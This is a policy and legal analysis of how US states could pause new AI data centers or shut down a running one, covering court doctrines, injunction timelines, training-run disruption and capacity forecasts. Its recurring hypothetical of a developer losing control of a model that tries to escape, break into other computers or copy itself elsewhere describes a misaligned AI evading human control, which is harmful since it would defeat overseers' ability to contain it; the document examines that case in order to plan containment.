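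In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A state might not be able to enforce its zoning or emergency orders there, but it might still have some control over an outside utility that supplied the site. The Tennessee site, at Oak Ridge, is in Tennessee Valley Authority territory, so the governor might not have control over its power supply either.

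A company on private land could claim protection as a federal contractor. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for contract workers at one federal nuclear site to win compensation for illness, because the law made a federal contractor bear costs that other employers did not face.

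States can normally apply neutral rules to federal contractors, even when this costs the federal government money. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy supplying an Army camp. But a federal appeals court held in 2022 that California could not apply its ban on private detention centers to a company running them for immigration authorities. The ban would have given the state control over how the federal government detained people.

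The campus's claim to immunity would depend on what it did for the federal government. The claim would be weak if federal agencies only bought access to its finished models, as other customers do, but much stronger if the military had hired the whole campus to train a model for defense. The state could improve its chances by applying its order to any operator that had lost control of a model.

To override a halt, federal officials would also have to want the campus to keep running. If a developer admitted it had lost control, they might well support the shutdown, and a federal order to stop would remove many of the state's legal problems. They are more likely to resist a pause on new sites, because the danger there is less immediate and the administration's policy is to build.

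### The White House after the Texas election

In August, a few days after Abbott halted grid connections, Trump called Texas's opposition to data centers a "mistake" (Goldenstein 2026, *Trump calls Texas' data center opposition a "mistake"*). Hinojosa, who won the November election, has promised a moratorium in Texas, which has almost 23% of planned US data center capacity by The National's count. Three days after her win, Trump responded similarly, writing that he would work with states that wanted to get rich from AI and that "only foolish leadership" would refuse (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*).

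Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett sounded more relaxed the same day, telling CNBC that there was "plenty of room for data center growth to continue". Other accounts say he added that the administration wanted communities to decide, but Freedom Bunker (2026) could not find a transcript or video confirming this.

On November 20 Trump urged communities to bargain with developers for benefits such as lower utility bills, money for teachers and direct payments to residents, telling them to "make the deal", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, though he had not yet told his staff about the idea. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, another account of the briefing, reports that he told communities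 to make the companies pay "but don't shut them off".

The day before, the Senate had passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permitting reviews for power plants and transmission lines. Trump praised the bill, which the House still had to consider. More power plants might weaken a state's argument that the grid cannot support new data centers, but they would take years to build.

In these remarks Trump relied on persuasion and did not threaten to sue Texas. His litigation task force could still sue once Hinojosa takes office and orders her moratorium. The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised pauses, so a case against Texas would probably affect what they feel able to do.

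## What could data center owners argue in court?

The owner of a halted data center would do best to argue that state law did not give the official the power to issue the order, because a judge who agrees can cancel it. Constitutional claims are harder to win. The most familiar one, that the state has taken private property, normally leaves the order in place and leads to a payment much later.

Developers began bringing these claims against counties and cities in 2026, but no one appears to have sued over New York's or Texas's statewide pause. States are harder to sue than counties. A federal court generally cannot make a state pay damages, and under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984) it cannot order state officials to obey state law. An owner who thinks a governor exceeded the authority a state statute grants therefore has to sue in state court.

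### Did the official have the power?

Data center owners could argue that no statute or constitution gives the official the power to halt them, or that the official did not follow the required procedure. In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted three to two to ban new data centers for a year outside the county's cities. RCM Hill, a company with rights to buy 800 acres there, sued for $100 million. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) lists claims over property, due process and the Texas constitution, but the company mainly argued that Texas counties have no broad power to stop projects.

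Eight days after RCM Hill sued, Hill County's commissioners replaced the ban with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). RCM Hill then dropped the case, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees (KXXV, *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*). No judge ruled on the claims, so the case mainly shows that a small county will take little risk.

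The developer of what would be California's largest data center challenged Imperial County's emergency moratorium in court. It argued that such a moratorium requires a "current and immediate threat" and that local opposition isn't one, according to Mondaq. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported that the court struck the moratorium down because the county had not shown enough evidence of such a threat. The county started writing a new one. A governor who acted on an AI developer's admission that it had lost control of a model would have much better evidence than the county did, but a governor who paused every new site because future AI might be dangerous might not.

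State courts ruled differently on similar challenges to emergency orders in 2020. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the governor's closure of non-essential businesses. A month later, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, Wisconsin's supreme court struck down a stay-at-home order, partly because the official who signed it had skipped the state's rulemaking procedure.

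Developers could make the Wisconsin argument against both 2026 pauses, and it would have a fair chance. Its strength against a shutdown depends on the state's emergency statute. It would be strong in New York and weaker where the statute lets the governor take over private equipment.

### Vested rights in a permit

An owner with a vested right may finish or keep using a project under the rules that applied when the owner committed to it. States differ on when the right vests. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), a New York town revoked a permit for an industrial building after neighbors objected. The builder had already spent more than $4 million, and the state's highest court upheld the builder's right to build and its award of more than $5 million. California's supreme court was stricter in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). It held that Avco had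 no vested right to build because it had no building permit, even though it had spent more than $2 million preparing its land.

The difference matters because data center developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before construction begins, as Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) points out. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site after a county zoning permit confirmed that the use was allowed. Mondaq reports that the developer has sued to invalidate the county's moratorium, but no ruling has surfaced.

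Owners may also fail if they claim automatic approval because an agency missed a deadline. Two developers in Hood County, Texas, sued, arguing that their projects were approved because the county did not act within 30 days. A judge dismissed the case in July after the county argued that their filings were not the kind of development plan the deadline covers, according to KERA News' *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

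Most developers caught by a statewide pause have a weak vested-rights claim because they still need the permit that the state is withholding. New York avoided many of the stronger claims by exempting applications that were already complete.

A running campus has all its permits and clearly has vested rights, which protect it from zoning changes but don't entitle it to endanger the public. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the US Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a working brickyard in an area that had become residential, even though the owner said this cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

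### Taking property without compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires federal and state governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A government automatically takes property if it physically invades it or regulates land so heavily that the land has no economically beneficial use. *Knight v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville and Davidson County* traces these rules to the *Loretto* and *Lucas* decisions.

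For other regulatory takings claims, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the owner's economic loss, how much the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The owners of Grand Central Terminal lost that case after the city stopped them from building an office tower above the station.

The closest precedent for a pause is *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value when the moratorium ended. Owners would have to argue their case under the *Penn Central* test. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special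 skepticism, and Legal 500 says courts often treat 12 months as the reasonable limit. New York officials expect their pause to last about a year, and it would reach 12 months in July 2027.

Delay can also keep an owner out of court, because a takings claim normally requires a final decision. In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, Judge Hermandorfer wrote that Nashville has held up a building application since mid-2022, even though the application complied with every zoning rule. A trial judge dismissed the owner's suit, but the federal appeals court reversed and held that the takings and due process claims were ready to be heard, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The owner spent years establishing only that it could sue, but the ruling will help developers whose applications go unanswered.

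Whether an owner gets paid for a shutdown depends partly on how the state carries it out. If state engineers take over the switchgear, the owner can argue that the state has physically seized its property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the federal government's seizure of a coal mine to avert a wartime strike was a taking that required compensation, although the award was only $2,241.26. If the governor instead orders the operator to switch off the computers, the *Penn Central* test probably applies, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found no taking in the temporary business closures of 2020. For a Texas governor, taking over the equipment is probably the safer option under the emergency statute but the more expensive one under the Constitution.

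The state could also rely on an emergency exception, under which the government does not have to pay for property it destroys to stop an imminent danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia did not have to pay for the lost value of ornamental cedars it ordered cut down to protect apple orchards from disease. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023) to a Texas house that police wrecked while pursuing an armed fugitive.

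Texas's constitution also covers property that the government damages or destroys, and in *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980) the state's supreme court required the city to prove a great public necessity. A state could probably prove such a necessity on the day a developer reported losing control of a model, but this would be harder a month later if engineers had already isolated the model.

Even a strong takings claim seldom stops the government. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to bring such claims against local governments in federal court, but said judges have no reason to block the government's action if the owner can get compensation afterward.

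### Due process and equal treatment

Due process generally entitles an owner to notice and a hearing before the state takes away something it has a right to. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is enough by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. A developer who only hopes for a discretionary permit usually has no such right, so the claim is weak against a pause.

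DC Blox sued Nashville after the city paused data center permits. The company had bought more than 23 acres beside the city's zoo for about $23 million, and the city's zoning administrator had ruled that a data center was an acceptable use there, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). WTVF's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* reports that Judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine of the company's claims in October but let it revise three. He could not tell which property interest the constitutional claims relied on, and he left several questions of Tennessee law to the state's courts. He wrote that the company might feel it had received a "raw deal", but that this was not enough for a federal case.

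DC Blox also claimed that the city had favored another developer, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Richardson found that the two developers were not in similar positions, because the moratorium did not cover trade permits. Economic regulations generally need only a rational basis to survive an equal protection claim, and grid costs or water use easily provide one.

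ExoticRidge, a cryptocurrency company, has made due process and equal protection claims against a data center ban in Hawkins County, Tennessee, and argues that the county violated state law (Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit* (2026)). Unlike Hill County, which retreated, Hawkins County passed a resolution in July to ban data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with 12 commissioners in favor and two absent (Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County commissioners pass resolution to ban data centers* (2026)). No ruling on ExoticRidge's claims was found.

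The owner of a running data center has property at stake, but officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately halt mining that endangered the public. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A state that shut down a data center and offered no prompt hearing would probably lose on this point, but the judge could order a hearing without letting the computers restart.

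### Contracts and interstate commerce

The Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. Under *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a court asks whether the law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether it is a reasonable way to achieve a significant and legitimate public purpose. States usually win, as Minnesota did in *Home Building & Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), when the Supreme Court let it delay foreclosures during the Depression.

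Data center owners could argue that a pause or an emergency shutdown would disrupt their contracts to buy power and chips and to serve customers. But companies that buy electricity know that states regulate it heavily, and many commercial contracts excuse a company from performing when a government order prevents it. Preventing serious harm from a model would also be a legitimate purpose for a halt. The argument looks weak against a pause and even weaker against an emergency shutdown.

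The interstate commerce claim has a similar problem. A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral rule fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Data center owners would argue that their facilities serve customers in every state.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The justices agreed that a law is not automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. The *Pike* claim also failed, on a five-to-four vote. A halt that applied equally to local and outside companies would probably survive. A state that stopped a California developer's training run but let a local company continue an equally dangerous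 one would be much more likely to lose.

### Is training a model speech?

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An AI developer could argue that a model is also code, that its answers are expression, and that a state would violate the First Amendment by shutting down the computers that run it. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning goes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

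The state would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure raised no First Amendment problem, because the illegal conduct had nothing to do with the books. A shutdown over a model's attempts to escape or break into other computers would be similar. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld a law that could close the platform, because the government's concern was data collection by a foreign adversary.

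The owner would have a better speech claim if the state acted because it disliked the model's output, or singled out AI companies for a burden that other large electricity users did not face. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. But a pause that applies to all data centers because of grid costs has little to do with expression.

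### How quickly a judge can act

To reopen before the case ends, an owner needs a court order called a preliminary injunction. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and many state courts use a similar one. The owner must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. In federal court, an order issued without notice to the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

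Irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't repair later, is difficult for a business to show. Companies linked to the developer Trent Overhue sought injunctions against two moratoria in Missouri. One company won against Benton County in October (KSMU's *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* (2026)). Another lost against the city of Springfield on November 9 because it had not shown irreparable harm (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)). Lost profits may count as irreparable if the owner can't recover them because the state is immune from damages. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it let landlords resume evictions that a federal health agency had halted during the pandemic.

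Judges also sometimes stop data centers at opponents' request. In May 2026, a Minnesota judge halted a $1 billion Google project over whether its environmental review was adequate. The developer had estimated that delay could cost it $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

A short halt can end before a court finally rules on it, even in a fast case. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Twenty-two days later, a judge ordered him to return them, but an appeals court suspended that order, and the Supreme Court did not rule against him until June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Ordinary cases are slower. Nashville's permit pause was due to run from July 21 to December 1, according to the Nashville Scene, and DC Blox took 57 days to get an initial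 decision, which it lost. Denton, Texas, approved a pause of only 90 days (CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*).

A state could finish a three-day shutdown before a judge held a full hearing. A request to reopen the data center would then usually be moot, because the judge would have nothing left to order, though a claim for money could continue. A year-long pause would give developers time to gather evidence, argue for an injunction and appeal.

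### Reopening the example campus

Suppose the governor orders the example campus to close on day 60 of its training run and the state cuts off all 1,000 MW. On day 61 the operator asks a state judge for a temporary restraining order. The table shows what each claim could achieve.

| Claim | Could it reopen the campus? | Could it bring money later? |
|---|---|---|
| No authority under state law | Yes; this is the most likely route | Usually not by itself |
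| Vested rights | Unlikely in an emergency | Possibly, if the state wrongly revoked a permit |
| Taking of property | Very unlikely | Yes, especially if the state seized equipment |
| Due process | Perhaps, if the state refused a prompt hearing | Probably little |
| Contracts | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Interstate commerce | Only if the order favored local companies | Unlikely |
| Speech | Only if the state targeted what the model said | Unlikely |

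The judge might well refuse to let the campus restart on day 61, whatever the statute allows. The operator would have a better chance at a hearing a week or two later, when the state would need to identify its legal power and show that the danger continued. At the pace of the steel case, the judge would rule on day 82. If the campus restarted that day from its last saved copy, it would finish the remaining 40 days of training on about day 122. In Texas, the state's appeal would normally suspend the injunction automatically, so the campus might stay closed even after the operator won.

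If engineers could isolate every copy of the model and check the machines, the operator could improve its chances by asking only to run other customers' work on the same chips. A judge would grant that more readily than permission to resume the dangerous run, and the state would have trouble explaining why 1,000 MW of harmless computing had to stay off. The state might reply that nobody could yet trust the machines, and early on the judge would probably accept that.

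A compensation claim could be very large. If the campus's computing is worth an assumed $30 million a day, a 40-day closure would cost about $1.2 billion. The state would argue that the developer's own failure caused most of the loss and that the emergency exception applies. A separate company that owned the chips would be a more sympathetic plaintiff because it had not lost control of anything. However, the exception does not depend on whether the owner was at fault.

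## Would action by one state slow frontier AI?

One state could delay a particular training run by weeks or months, but would probably do little to slow frontier AI as a whole. The largest sites are spread across many states, and developers can resume an interrupted run or move it. A state would have more effect if a developer's main training site were there, or if other large states acted at the same time.

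### Where the large sites are

By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with computing hardware totaling 15.7 GW. Texas had 15 of these sites, Ohio and Virginia had seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa had four each. But three of the five largest sites were in other states. The table shows Epoch's figures for computing hardware, with the state added.

| Largest in operation, late November 2026 | Largest when complete |
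|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee: 1,246 MW | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin: 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana: 1,037 MW | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana: 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene, Texas: 824 MW | OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico: 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio: 676 MW | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana: 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta, Georgia: 636 MW | Colossus 2, Tennessee: 1,531 MW in 2027 |

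Epoch's ranking from early November had put New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at about 946 MW.

No state appears twice in either column. None of the five largest planned sites is in Texas or New York, so the 2026 pauses in those states would not have affected them, regardless of length. New York had almost no large AI sites when Hochul signed her order (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

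The five largest working sites have about 28% of the hardware capacity that Epoch tracks, and Colossus 2 alone has 8%. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing in March 2026, although Epoch looks for the biggest sites first. Much of the rest is at smaller or less visible sites, and a developer might use some of it to replace a lost site.

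### What a power cut does to a training run

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, over a huge number of small steps. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to continue from that point. If the power fails, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, usually minutes or hours, and can resume when the power returns.

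Developers have to plan for interruptions anyway, because chips and cables often fail in a large cluster. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. The cluster still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

The example campus has 40 days of training left on day 60. If the state cuts the 700 MW of grid power and the turbines keep supplying 300 MW, the campus keeps 30% of its power. If computing falls in proportion, the rest of the run takes about 133 days (40 ÷ 0.3) and ends around day 193.

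The result depends heavily on whether the power comes back, whether the state also stops the turbines, and whether the developer finds another site. The last two rows of the table assume that the developer can get a checkpoint off the campus, and their moving times are illustrative.

| What happens on day 60 | Days to finish | Day the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 100 |
| Grid power off, turbines running | About 133 | About 193 |
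| Grid power off for 30 days, turbines running | 61 | 121 |
| All power off for 30 days | 70 | 130 |
| All power off; run resumes after 10 days at a site with half the computing | 90 | 150 |
| All power off; run resumes after 3 days at an equally large site | 43 | 103 |

A temporary cut delays the run by the length of the cut multiplied by the share of computing lost. Losing 70% of the computing for 30 days delays the run by 21 days. A grid shortage that took away the 700 MW for six hours would delay it by about four hours.

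The 133-day figure assumes that the campus was using its full 1,000 MW. According to Epoch, large AI sites typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of maintenance and idle time. If the campus was drawing 800 MW before the cut, the remaining 300 MW would be 37.5% of its earlier power, and the run would take about 107 more days. If it was drawing 600 MW, the run would take 80 more days.

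The developer could also run more of its chips at reduced power, since cutting a chip's power usually slows it by a smaller proportion. But engineers would have to reconfigure the run for the smaller supply, and turbines need maintenance. A grid cut alone would still leave the training run operating in the state, and 133 days is plenty of time for a dangerous model to do harm.

Stopping the turbines too would halt the run. It would also turn off the machines that store the checkpoints, and the developer has found no copy of the model elsewhere. If the state cut only the grid supply, the storage could keep running on turbine power, and someone could send a checkpoint to another site. The state therefore has good reason to cut both supplies at about the same time and to keep the storage off afterward.

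A power cut disrupts a finished model much less than one still in training. Developers normally keep several copies and serve customers from more than one data center, so a model shut down in one state can keep running in another. Serving a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

### Moving the run to another site

Sending a checkpoint across the country is the easy part of moving a training run. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 16 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in about 21 minutes. The training data and software take longer to send, but a large developer may already have copies at its other sites.

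Finding enough free chips is much harder. The campus has roughly 710 to 830 MW of computing hardware, and only Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene are clearly in that range. Developers do rent from one another, and Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. But companies rarely leave a site of that size idle, so the developer would have to displace other work, probably its own. A company with several large sites could take chips from its customers within days, but one with most of its chips on this campus could not.

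Moving the chips would be even slower. Workers would have to disconnect thousands of racks, truck them to a building with enough power and cooling, and wire them together again. That could take months, and the state could also forbid removing equipment while its order was in force.

Developers could also divide the run among several smaller sites. In ordinary training the chips exchange results at every step, so the sites need very fast links and software that tolerates the distance. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Microsoft has since linked its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so they can work on the same training job. If Georgia shut down the site there during such a job, the engineers could continue in Wisconsin after an interruption, but more slowly.

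A responsible developer that had lost control of a model would not want to resume the run anywhere until it understood what went wrong. Relocation is a concern mainly if the developer is reckless, or if the model has access to chips elsewhere and can copy itself. A single state's order could not prevent relocation in either case.

### How much new capacity a pause would delay

Estimates of how much capacity a pause on new facilities would put at risk vary widely, partly because many announced projects will never be built. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep*, published two days after the November elections, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 25% of planned US capacity is in Texas and about 45% is in states where Democrats could restrict data centers. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026)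 quotes Goldman as saying that Democrats in those states are "likely to further restrict" data centers, which is a stronger claim.

Other counts give similar shares but different totals. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated in August that Abbott's halt on grid connections affected almost 49.8 GW of projects, about 20% of the national pipeline (Utility Dive, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026). *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counted 88.4 GW in Texas and 158.6 GW, or 41% of the pipeline, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause.

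Far less than this is about to open. More than 70% of the Texas projects in BloombergNEF's count were at an early stage. The firm expected only about 1.2 GW to start up in ERCOT between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, and about 8.25 GW through 2030, Utility Dive reported. Modo Energy, another research firm, is much more optimistic. It counts 25 GW already under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW permitted, and 90 GW only announced or under study, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*.

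Suppose a state with 25% of planned national capacity imposes a pause, and half of that capacity relocates without delay. The other half, 12.5% of the national total, is delayed by the length of the pause. A one-year pause would therefore delay planned capacity nationwide by an average of 12.5% of a year, or about six and a half weeks. If Hinojosa's promised moratorium lasted 225 days, the average delay would be about 28 days.

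Even this probably overstates the effect, because it assumes every planned project still needs approval. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to open still does. If that share also held in the pausing state, the pause would affect 4% of national capacity. After half of that capacity moved elsewhere, 2% would be late.

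Rystad Energy's own forecast is close to that figure. It expects 121 GW of new capacity between 2027 and 2030, and expects a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW of it, or 2.5%. Extending pauses by a year would delay more than 10 GW, leaving the country with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Most of the delayed capacity would arrive by the end of 2030.

The amount of capacity delayed also depends on how quickly agencies resume approvals after a pause. Rystad assumes that approvals restart about two months after the pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the delayed capacity would rise from 3 GW to about 7 GW. But construction problems cause more delay, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

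Some analysts expect a larger effect. The investment bank UBS thinks about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 is at risk, according to Reuters. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity was newly at risk after the elections, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). Capacity can be at risk without ending up late, which explains some of the gap between these figures and Rystad's. In a November 24 note, Goldman still thought 52 GW could come online in 2028, though it said new policies might moderate growth, according to Reuters' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

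All of these forecasts cover data centers in general. Frontier developers have money, customers and experienced builders, so their projects are more likely than most to get permits early and to begin operating. A pause may affect many speculative projects but relatively few of the sites that matter for frontier AI.

### Do projects move to other states?

Developers frequently apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the best site, according to Goldman Sachs. If one of those states pauses, a developer may choose another. A developer without a second site has less reason to leave. A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build after its permits arrive, so starting again elsewhere could easily take longer than waiting out a seven-month pause. The assumption that half of the projects move without any delay therefore seems high for a short pause.

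Power supply also limits where data centers can go. The American Public Power Association reports that Goldman expects supplies to tighten only slightly in Texas and Georgia, where companies are building many power plants. Goldman thinks grids in the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest may have to turn some data centers away, and that supplies are already very tight in Tennessee, New England and Florida. If the promised pauses in Texas and Georgia go ahead, developers could lose access to two of the places with the most room for new data centers.

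States that remain open to data centers are also setting stricter terms for them. From January 2027, Virginia will require new large customers to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. For the campus's 700 MW of grid power, the collateral would be up to $1.05 billion. Rystad expects such terms to discourage speculative projects more, and for longer, than the pauses do.

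Chips may turn out to be scarcer than data center buildings. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, the bigger worry is whether Texas data centers can get enough chips. If chips are scarcer, a pause would have little immediate effect on national computing, because the chips meant for a delayed site could go to a finished one in another state.

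No frontier AI project is known to have left Texas or New York because of the 2026 pauses. There is some evidence that companies might build less rather than relocate. According to Freedom Bunker, The Wall Street Journal reported after the elections that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for their 2027 construction. This suggests they may not have expected to replace every delayed site easily.

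### The shift to on-site power

The evidence that pauses encourage on-site power is stronger, though much of it comes from people who sell the equipment. Mickey McKee, chief executive of Kodiak Gas Services, said that Abbott's August halt "does nothing but benefit" companies like Kodiak, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. Another supplier, Atlas Energy Solutions, said it had roughly 8 to 10 GW of possible business before the halt, so the shift to on-site power had already begun.

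Chevron's plan to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW of gas power in West Texas has several motives. Kern wrote for OilPrice.com that the plant could move ahead during the halt because it needs no grid connection. But state officials had also made clear that data centers should bring their own power, and gas in the area is so cheap that sellers at the region's main hub paid buyers to take it on 118 of the first 131 trading days of 2026. Kern cites an estimate of about 38 GW of announced on-site gas plants in Texas, several of them without customers.

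A pause on air permits would also apply to developers that generate power on site. Rystad Energy expects about half of Texas's planned capacity to be in data centers that generate at least some of their own power. A new freeze would affect most of them, because their air permits usually take longer than the roughly two months between the end of the September freeze and Hinojosa's inauguration. If a state paused only grid connections, it could end up with more data centers that no utility can switch off.

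### When one state could matter

A state has the most influence when a developer depends on one site there. According to Epoch, larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. Epoch also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record grows about 3.3-fold in a year. If a developer started level with the leader but could not expand for a year, its main site would end up with less than a third of the capacity of the leader's.

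An Indiana state order that held up New Carlisle's expansion could set back Anthropic's plans. Wisconsin will have the largest site of all if Microsoft finishes Fairwater as planned. Neither state is among the five with the most data centers, so the number of data centers in a state is a poor indicator of whether its governor could affect frontier AI.

Even then, the state would mostly slow one company. Its competitors could keep training at their own sites, and one of them might produce the most capable model instead. This limitation matters much less in an emergency, when the state would only need to stop one dangerous model.

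Several large states acting together could delay much more capacity than one state could, because projects would have fewer places to go. If states with 45% of planned capacity paused at once and half of their projects still moved, 22.5% of national capacity would be delayed. If only a quarter of the projects could move, about 34% would be delayed, nearly three times the result for one state with 25% of planned capacity. Like the simple sum, these figures assume that every project still needs approval.

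Thomas counts about 130 GW of planned capacity in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, a third of the national pipeline. Their incoming governors all support some kind of pause, but they may not act at the same time or in the same way. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a pause until projects meet conditions on labor, utility costs and energy supply. She has not said whether she would order it herself, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction, and Democrats have won a majority on the utility commission.

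If one state halted data centers, developers could still build in others. Rystad Energy estimates that about half of the expected capacity not yet under construction is in states with no statewide pause and no change of regulator, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana. If several states paused construction without an agreement among them, any one could lift its pause to attract the projects the others had delayed.

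### Competition between states and the move abroad

States have long competed for data centers with tax breaks and faster permits, as the energy research group ACEEE notes. A state that pauses construction immediately loses jobs and tax revenue, but shares any safety benefit from slower AI with every other state. Each governor would therefore prefer that other states pause. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because of a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to Izaguirre. New York had few large AI projects to lose, which made a pause easier but also meant that it did little to slow frontier AI.

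The industry uses a similar argument against statewide pauses. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Axios (*The best and worst states for AI data centers*, 2026) that for every community that doesn't want a data center, there could be another that does. This argument favors local choice, but it also suggests that a pause in one place would mostly change where companies build.

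Competition among states for data centers has weakened a little. Several states have reduced tax benefits for data centers, including Iowa, which limited its sales tax exemptions for new facilities, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data centers and their energy use trends in state capitals*. If enough states become more demanding, a developer gains less by moving to another state. Scarcer approvals also favor companies that already have sites. Analysts told Reuters that a slowdown could increase the value of the capacity that big technology companies own or lease. Those companies include some of the leading frontier developers, so a pause could strengthen their position against smaller rivals.

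Opponents of state restrictions also warn that the work would move abroad. *AI and US Midterm Elections* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists "offshoring of AI infrastructure" among the possible results of stricter rules, and Trump and technology companies say that state regulation helps China. A company building abroad would still need land, power and permits, and might have to pay the tax Trump has threatened. Federal export controls also limit where the most advanced chips can go. If one state imposed a pause of a few months, waiting or moving to another state would almost always be easier than building abroad.

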